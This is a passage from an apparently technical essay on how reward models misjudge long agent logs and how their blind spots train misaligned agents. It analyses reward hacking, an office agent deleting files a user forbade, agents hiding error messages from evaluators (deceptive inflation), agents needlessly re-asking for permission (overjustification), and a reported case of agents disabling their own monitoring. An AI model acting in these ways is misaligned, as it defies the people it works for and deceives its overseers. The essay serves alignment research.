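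Wen and colleagues measure rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if a judge orders every pair correctly, 0 on average for guessing and −1 if every pair is reversed. On the part with conflicts, 14 of 16 models had a negative correlation. GLM-4.6 had −0.568, which would mean it ordered about 22 per cent of the pairs correctly if there were no ties. In one example, it wrote that the two prompts conflicted and that the user's latest request should win. It had found both messages but applied the wrong rule, so a longer memory or more layers wouldn't have corrected the verdict.

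Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 22 judges, reaching a correlation of 0.609 when it checked each constraint separately, compared with 0.755 for people. Dedicated reward models can't check constraints separately. When they judged each response as a whole, none exceeded 0.133, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513 on the same task.

Numerical constraints, such as a limit on words or paragraphs, were among the easier ones for the judges, who did worse on constraints about style or an assumed situation. But the responses average only about 1,250 characters, so this is weak evidence of how well judges would count deletions in a long log. The judges were also worse at detecting violations than at confirming that a response met a constraint, and detecting violations matters more when the constraint is a ban.

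Written reasoning improved these results. With reasoning switched off, GLM-4.6's score on the checklist task fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.285 to 0.253.

### What retraining can cure

If retraining a model with the same architecture fixes a failure, the architecture could already represent the correct answer. The retraining experiment in *LongRM* provides some evidence of this kind.

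Tang and colleagues needed long training examples with reliable labels, but even strong models judged long inputs badly. They cut each document down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the short version. They then put irrelevant passages back until the input reached the desired length, and kept the verdict as the label. After training a model on these examples, they trained it further by rewarding explanations that agreed with the verdict. The whole procedure took at most 36 hours per model on eight processors.

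Retraining raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 0.8 to 73.9 per cent for Con-J-Qwen2-7B and from 25.2 to 87.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B. It did not change the number of layers or the kind of attention, so neither feature had made the correct rankings impossible. The gains at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens are weaker evidence, because both models started far below chance and rose to between 48 and 56 per cent. A model that learned only to format its guesses would improve by about as much.

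When the researchers trained two scalar models on similar data, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. They suggest the gain was small because the models were already accurate and there were few long training examples. Scalar models also had no formatting errors to correct, so a large part of the judges' gains may have come from producing more answers in a usable format.

Differences between model generations also suggest that training affects performance. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.33 per cent, while the older Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times as many parameters, averaged 51.79. Tang and colleagues attribute such differences to better training data and methods. Benchmark results therefore become outdated as training improves. The newest judges in these four benchmarks came out in late 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

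None of these successes shows that retraining would fix a reward model's errors on all five example rules. A few layers of attention can find the relevant passage in a document, because that mostly requires looking something up, not following hundreds of swaps. If retraining doesn't fix an error, the architecture may still be able to express the right answer, because training may have needed more data or a different method.

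### Other causes of errors on long logs

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model didn't receive the relevant part of the history. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports results from eight judges on an outside test set. On trajectories of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76 to 57 per cent, and the share of failed runs that judges accepted as successful rose from 20 to 37 per cent. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often weren't enough to confirm that the agent had completed a long task.

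A judge can avoid this by requesting more of the record. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a trained judge with 9 billion parameters that makes more tool calls on longer trajectories. In one reported set-up, its F1 score on AgentRewardBench was 75.9 per cent. F1 accounts for both the successes a judge misses and the failures it marks as successes.

A judge's performance also depends on the question it is asked. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (November 2026) tested models in simulated household tasks and online shopping. When acting as agents, the models often completed an easy part of a task before a part that had to come first. The same models could recognise the value of the actions they had overlooked when they acted as judges, provided they saw the whole trajectory and had to say whether each action had helped.

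Attention may also become too thin. Suppose a revocation has an attention score that is higher by s than the scores of n other tokens. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

With a lead of s = 8, the weight is 0.87 among 440 other tokens but only 0.03 among 88,000. Restoring it to 0.87 requires a lead of 13.3. Training on long logs can teach the network to produce a larger lead, so dilution depends on both the architecture and the training data. In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues found that key facts received little attention, and irrelevant text received more, even though another measure showed that the key facts strongly influenced the model's output. They didn't test whether changing the attention would correct the model's verdicts.

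Errors by raters can look like a limit of the network. If raters overlook a revocation in a share q of comparisons, the score difference that best fits their choices is

$$r(\text{obedient}) - r(\text{disobedient}) = \ln \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The difference is 2.2 at q = 0.1, 0.85 at q = 0.3, and zero at q = 0.5. Raters probably overlook more in longer logs, so even a perfect network would learn smaller differences for those logs, and more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help.

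Researchers can check for each cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the errors |
|---|---|
| Missing input | give the model the complete log |
| Unusable answers | report them separately, or read the verdict from the probabilities of the two options |
| Position bias | present each pair in both orders |
| Too few long logs in training | retrain the same network on longer logs |
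| Diluted attention | remove irrelevant events but keep the others in order |
| Errors by raters | use logs that a program can label |
| Wrong idea of which message has priority | state the priority in the judge's instructions or the training data |

### A test with reordered histories

A more decisive test would use pairs of logs that contain the same events in different orders, where one log satisfies a rule and the other violates it. A model then couldn't succeed just by detecting which events occurred. A program can generate the logs and label them without errors. The example logs for the order, tally, latest-word and swap rules already come in such pairs.

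The toggle rule needs to change because reordering the presses doesn't affect the final position. It can instead require the setting to be in its original position when the agent hands over its work. The logs "press, press, hand over, press" and "press, hand over, press, press" both contain three presses and one handover, but only the first obeys this rule.

The test would repeat each type of pair at several lengths, such as 20, 100, 440, 2,000 and 10,000 events. It should vary the number of relevant events separately from the amount of filler. A decline in performance when only the filler grows suggests that the model has trouble finding the relevant events, while a decline that depends on the number of swaps is more likely to come from trouble tracking them. For scalar models, the researchers should record the difference between the two scores as well as which is higher, since a missed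 distinction appears as a difference of zero.

Other research suggests some controls:

- **Wording.** Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models the same limit on the length of an answer in different words. Eleven models complied 49.5 per cent of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 28.9 per cent of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". These models wrote answers and didn't judge them, but the result is a reason to word each event and rule identically in both logs and at every length.
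- **Amount of work.** Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that a longer task can contain more work without any part of it being harder. They propose comparing the result with a prediction from short stages. Small errors accumulate over many messages, so only a result below that prediction would suggest that length itself causes trouble.
- **Number of pairs.** If a model makes no errors on N pairs, its true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/N. Showing that it misjudges fewer than one pair in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 pairs for each rule and length.

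To separate training from architecture, researchers would fine-tune the same network twice, once on short logs only and once on logs of every tested length. They would then repeat this with a recurrent or hybrid network of similar size. The patterns would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Errors at every length before fine-tuning, none afterwards | the original comparisons didn't teach the rule |
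| After short training, the order and tally rules hold on longer logs but the other three fail | the limit on length generalization that the theory of counting programs predicts for transformers |
| After short training, all five rules fail as the filler grows | diluted attention or trouble recognising events |
| After training on long logs, only the swap rule still fails, and deeper networks last longer | too few layers for the number of swaps |

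No published study appears to have run this test on reward models. Existing benchmarks change what an agent did, said or wrote down, so their pairs usually differ in content as well as order. Even the last result in the table would not prove a depth limit. Known constructions let a transformer with dozens of layers track swaps in logs of practical length, so training might not have found a solution that the network could express. Stronger evidence would be that the number of swaps the network can handle roughly doubles with each additional group of layers.

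## How an error in the reward becomes misaligned behaviour

When a reward model misses a distinction, it causes harm only through the policy trained on its scores. For example, suppose it can't tell a forbidden deletion from a permitted one. If the deletion doesn't affect the score in any other way, training won't discourage it. If the deletion helps the agent finish its task, training can turn a rare mistake into the agent's usual behaviour.

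### What training does to the odds of a violation

Many training methods push a policy towards high scores but charge it for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The charge is usually proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(h)/π₀(h)) over the histories h that the new policy π produces. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(h)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

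where β is the price of moving away. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the same trade-off as a fixed budget for the divergence, within which the policy maximises its reward.

To find the best policy, suppose that a tiny amount of probability moves from history B to history A. Per unit of probability, the objective changes by

$$\left[r(A) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}\right] - \left[r(B) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

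At the optimum this must be zero, because otherwise a move in one direction would improve the objective. Rearranging gives the odds of A against B:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Each history's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β).

Suppose that before training, the office agent deletes the drafts in 1 per cent of logs that contain the ban, so the odds of a violation are 1:99. The user also wants the drive below its storage limit, and deleting the drafts achieves this, which can add 0.5 to the score. With β = 0.1, the optimum is as follows:

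| What the reward model does | Score of the violation minus score of obedience | Odds multiplied by | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the violation, no credit for the storage limit | 0 | 1 | 1:99 |
| Misses the violation, 0.5 for the storage limit | +0.5 | 148 | about 3:2 |
| Subtracts 2 for the violation, adds 0.5 for the storage limit | −1.5 | 0.0000003 | about 1 to 320 million |

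If the reward model gives tidy logs the same score with or without the forbidden deletion, training doesn't change the ratio between the two, but violations can still become more common. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the starting policy's logs are tidy but include the deletion, 49.5 per cent are tidy without it, and the remaining half are sloppy, also without it. If training eliminates the sloppy logs, the share of violations doubles to 1 per cent.

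With the extra 0.5, the optimal policy has a violation rate of only 60 per cent because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. A policy that always deleted the drafts would gain 0.50 in reward and lose 0.46 to the penalty, a net gain of 0.04. A policy with a 60 per cent violation rate gains 0.30 and loses 0.21, a net gain of 0.09.

The violation rate would be 2.7 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.05. A developer could prevent most violations by choosing a large β, but that also limits the improvements that training is meant to produce. When Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in creative writing, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the best policy. Its peak rating was above 1,100, compared with less than 400 for the largest value.

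The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimisation systematically forces a policy into the "null space" of its evaluator, meaning the differences in behaviour that don't affect the score. The formula supports a weaker claim. Optimisation doesn't favour either side of a difference that doesn't affect the score, so it pushes the policy towards violating the human intention only when the violation comes with something else that raises the score.

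The formula assumes that training reaches its optimum and can set the probability of each history separately. In practice, training stops earlier, some runs have no KL penalty, and an update that changes one behaviour also changes similar ones. The numbers therefore show the direction and rough strength of the pressure, but they can't be used to forecast what a particular agent will do.

### A judge that misses old revocations

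A reward model that misses a type of violation probably misses it only in some histories. For example, a judge might detect a forbidden deletion only if it comes within 50 steps of the message revoking permission. The judge may have been trained on short logs, or its attention may be spread across too many messages to find older ones.

With the numbers above, a deletion 20 steps after the ban scores 1.5 less than obedience, and a deletion 400 steps after the ban scores 0.5 more. If the user revokes permission at step 40 and the agent can delete the drafts at step 60, the trained policy almost never deletes them. If the opportunity comes at step 440, it deletes them in about 60 per cent of logs. A developer who tests the agent on logs of 60 events would see it stop deleting whenever the user tells it to.

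The same training also reinforces delayed deletion. Suppose the agent could delete the drafts at any time, and the starting policy sometimes waits a long time before doing so. Logs of these late deletions also receive the extra 0.5, so they become more common relative to logs in which the drafts survive. The agent could then appear to be waiting until supervision lapses, although the policy doesn't need to represent the judge's limit or plan around it to behave this way.

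If the judge also misses old permissions, it marks down a deletion that the user permitted 200 steps earlier. The agent then learns through training to leave permitted work undone or to keep asking for permission it already has.

### Why a good accuracy score can hide the problem

Suppose that 2 per cent of the comparisons in a test set turn on an old revocation. The judge guesses on those and is right on all the others. Its accuracy is

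$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$$

Real benchmarks would rarely reveal the missing 1 per cent. The best judge on Plan-RewardBench was right on about 70 per cent of 1,171 pairs, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

A judge with equally few errors can train a much safer policy if its errors are spread out. Suppose a second judge misses one violation in a hundred, at random each time it reads a log. The average penalty for a violation falls only from 2 to 1.98, so the trained policy still almost never deletes the drafts. If the judge instead misses the same one in a hundred violating logs every time, training can find those logs, but the violation rate is still only about 1.5 per cent. The judge that misses old revocations produces a rate of 60 per cent because all its errors favour the same behaviour.

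Accuracy on a fixed test set also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Suppose every task contains an old revocation and the agent attempts each task twice. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, the agent obeys the revocation in exactly one of the two attempts in about 2 per cent of pairs. At 60 per cent, the share of these mixed pairs rises to 48 per cent. The judge's accuracy on the new pairs falls to 76 per cent if it guesses on the mixed pairs, and to 52 per cent if the storage credit always makes it choose the violation. Raychev and colleagues likewise treat agreement on human-written stories and agreement on a policy's changing output as different measurements.

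Even perfect accuracy may not be enough, because how far apart two scores are matters as well as which is higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested this by shrinking the differences between outputs' true rewards without changing their order. This reward model was perfectly accurate but trained a worse policy than less accurate models with more widely spread scores. A reward model that averages over all 440 steps of the office agent's log has the same weakness. It always scores the obedient log higher, but only by 0.002, which reduces the odds of a violation by 2 per cent when β = 0.1.

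### Shortcuts that favour the violation

The extra 0.5 in the example is a legitimate reward for meeting the storage limit. A reward model can also favour a violation because of a shortcut, a feature that often appears in good answers in the training data but doesn't make them good. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied such shortcuts in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using scalar reward models they trained on two sets of human preferences about conversations.

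They trained the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Every comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each comparison, they calculated

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in training data}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{held out})$$

If the models predict a choice with probability 0.9 after training on it and 0.3 otherwise, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. A high score means the models learned the individual case, but their general rule still predicts the wrong choice.

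On comparisons they hadn't seen, the reward models relied heavily on simple features such as length and compliance with the request. They generalised readily to cases where the rater preferred the answer that complied, but had to memorise those where the rater preferred a refusal. In one dataset, apart from the rater's own scores, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written the answer. In the other, the reward models memorised features of a group of raters recruited in a second wave.

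The models also memorised a comparison more when the rater strongly preferred one answer, as measured by how much they improved on that comparison when it was in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal model would do the reverse and save memorisation for subtle or disputed cases. A log whose rating depends on one old message is subtle in this sense.

These results suggest how a reward model that misses a distinction could encourage misaligned behaviour. An agent that leaves the drafts alone and reports that it couldn't meet the storage limit looks less compliant than one that deletes them to meet it. If the reward model doesn't connect the deletion with the ban, nothing offsets its preference for compliance, so it gives the deletion a higher reward. However, Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test long agent logs, and their analysis finds associations between features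 and predictions, not causes inside the network.

### Policies trained on rewards that miss part of the behaviour

*RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with rewards that don't depend on how an agent reaches its result. The tasks have rules that don't affect success, such as checking a precondition before acting, reading something before changing it, and not repeating a request that was just refused. The first two resemble the order rule. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules on nearly every attempt. The table gives averages over three runs.

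| Reward during training | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 3.71 |
| Outcome, with a penalty for violations | 0.66 |

The agents with the penalty took about three times as many productive actions as the others, so they didn't avoid violations by doing less. The comparison shows that rewarding only the outcome doesn't teach such rules, but it doesn't show whether this makes violations more common than they were before training. The outcome reward was also designed not to penalize any violation, so the experiment is only an analogy for a learned judge that misses some violations because they depend on an old message.

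*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes similar results from several experiments in which the overseer couldn't see everything. In 2017, people judged by video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. In a 2024 experiment, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another experiment that year, a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge, which made it look as if the model had completed a checklist.

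*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of such cases. An evaluator sees an observation of each history, forms a belief about what happened and uses that belief to compare histories. With unlimited comparisons, standard training produces a reward model that gives each history the value the evaluator expects from the observation. Two histories that look the same to the evaluator therefore get the same score, and the best policy under this reward is the one whose histories look best to the evaluator.

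In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the second installation leaves no trace in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether it failed with its errors hidden or the agent never attempted it. An evaluator who doesn't suspect hidden errors strongly enough teaches the agent to hide them. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the researchers had calculated.

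Their main theorem compares any policy that is optimal for the evaluator's impression but not for the true goal with a policy that is optimal for the true goal but not for the evaluator's impression. The first policy must have at least one of two faults. Either it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the second policy does, which they call deceptive inflation, or it sacrifices real value to prevent the evaluator from underestimating them, which they call overjustification. An office agent that keeps asking for permission it already has would be overjustifying. Deceptive inflation, as defined, doesn't require any intention to deceive.

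The theory can also describe a network that receives the whole log. In a scalar reward model, the vector at the last token serves as the observation. Lang and colleagues could sometimes repair the training by modelling what the evaluator had been able to see, which produced the correct policy in three of four small tests where standard training had failed. But this repair wouldn't help if the raters saw everything and the network itself lost the distinction between two logs, because reinterpreting the labels can't separate logs that still produce the same vector.

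### What happens as training continues

Researchers who study how policies exploit flawed rewards have mostly not asked which distinctions those rewards miss. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised policies against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, but beyond some point it levelled off or fell while the policy continued to optimise the proxy, an effect called over-optimisation.

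Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

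The gain grows slowly once there is plenty of relevant data. If every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit that comes from the data by only about 40 per cent. A law of this shape closely fitted the researchers' results with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons.

The law suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), so that the policy uses what can be learned from the data without going much further. But this budget doesn't protect against a missed distinction, because it limits how far the policy moves in total, not which behaviours change. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant, ln(pM) is 5.7. Raising the rate of forbidden deletions from 1 to 60 per cent uses only 2.1, and raising it from 1 to 100 per cent uses 4.6.

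More comparisons reduce a reward model's random errors, but the model will still miss a distinction between two kinds of history if its network can't separate them or the comparisons never include them.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger policies find flaws sooner. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and smaller ones were near their best at the end of training. With an Answer-Only judge of the same size, larger policies got higher ratings. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally.

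A policy can also get a high rating despite a flaw that the judge can't detect. In one of Raychev and colleagues' best-rated pairings of equal size, 94 per cent of the policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. The judge compared two stories for one prompt at a time, so its input didn't show that nearly all the other stories began with that line too.

### Reasons the policy may behave better than its reward

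A policy can't be rewarded for a violation it never produces, and its earlier training affects which violations it produces at first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide good evidence for this. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems with judges that sometimes accepted empty or meaningless answers. Before this training, the policy gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the runs that started without extra examples showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

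The researchers then taught the policy to produce each kind of bad answer occasionally. In all 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the first flaw that the policy exploited was the one with the highest value of

$$\text{how often the starting policy gives the answer} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

The judge's error rate alone identified the right flaw in only six of those runs. In the main runs, no flaw took hold when this product was below 0.75 per cent.

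Starting habits also have a large effect in the formula for the odds. If the office agent initially broke an old ban as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' policy gave bad answers, about once in 9,200 logs, a 148-fold increase would bring the rate to only 1.6 per cent. But breaking an old ban is an easier mistake to make than giving a meaningless answer to a mathematics problem. An agent that loses track of a message from 400 steps earlier will delete the drafts by accident, so a starting rate of 1 per cent is plausible.

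Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on hard problems. When few honest attempts succeed, a bad answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded one in its group, so its advantage is about 2.6 times what it would be on easy problems. The office agent would be in a similar situation if it couldn't meet the storage limit without deleting the drafts.

The policy may also have the same limits as the reward model, since both are usually transformers and sometimes the same network. A policy that can't detect old revocations can't selectively violate them, but this doesn't make the agent safer, because it will still violate them if it deletes files whenever no recent message forbids it. A perfect reward wouldn't fix this behaviour either. In the LSTM experiments, even agents trained on the true reward did poorly when they lacked the hidden information it depended on. The developer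 would have to improve the policy as well as the reward model.

Experiments on differences in ability between policies and judges are inconclusive. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that within one model family, policies tended to exploit weaker judges sooner, but policy size had mixed effects.

The policy may also generalize better than its reward. A network that learns to obey recent revocations may use the same internal features for old ones, so penalties for recent violations would reduce old violations too. This argument is strong when the two logs have equal scores, because the reward then doesn't favour violating old revocations. It is weaker when a violation earns extra reward, because training then reinforces the violation each time the policy ignores an old revocation and meets the storage limit.

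*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined what language models learn from a judge and carry over to new questions. The models learned how often to answer and which kinds of question to stop answering, but almost nothing about which answers are right. When the judge rewarded wrong answers, the errors did not spread beyond the training questions. Rejections had a wider effect, and just twelve rejected answers could make a model stop answering a whole category of questions, even though it still had the knowledge to answer them. The loss did not show in its accuracy or overall refusal rate.

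This evidence suggests that the office agent's error may stay in the training tasks if a forbidden deletion resembles a wrong answer to one question, but may spread if it is more like a general habit of acting or holding back. An experiment could distinguish these cases by training an agent with a judge that penalises violations of recent instructions but misses violations of old ones, then testing the agent on new tasks. The studies of partial blindness so far don't vary the age of the instruction.

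### Telling this failure from similar ones

The same misaligned behaviour can have several causes. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation", and no evidence links the cases to a reward model's architecture.

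Wrong labels can also cause this behaviour. If raters overlook the ban, the reward model would train the agent to break it, even if its network could represent the latest-word rule perfectly.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose every revocation in the training tasks comes fewer than 20 steps before the agent can delete anything. A policy that obeys all revocations and one that obeys only recent ones then behave identically in training and earn the same reward. The reward model would have penalised a deletion 400 steps after a revocation, but no training log contained one. After deployment, an agent that learned to obey only recent revocations could behave just like one trained with a reward model that missed old revocations.

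A developer can distinguish these causes by examining the log of a violation next to a copy in which the agent obeys:

| Cause | Raters' preference | Reward model's scores | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed distinction | the obedient log | equal | comparisons that turn on old messages, a different architecture or a program that tracks permissions |
| Wrong labels | the violation, or evenly split | higher for the violation, or equal | more careful rating |
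| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | the obedient log | higher for the obedient log | training tasks with longer gaps |

The two logs must be equally successful in other respects. If only the violation meets the storage limit, its score includes the extra 0.5, which could hide a small penalty for breaking the ban. In the obedient copy, the agent could instead delete an unprotected folder of the same size. The raters in this check also need to be alerted to the ban, and the developer should compare their answers with the original labels, because the check has to detect oversights in the original rating.
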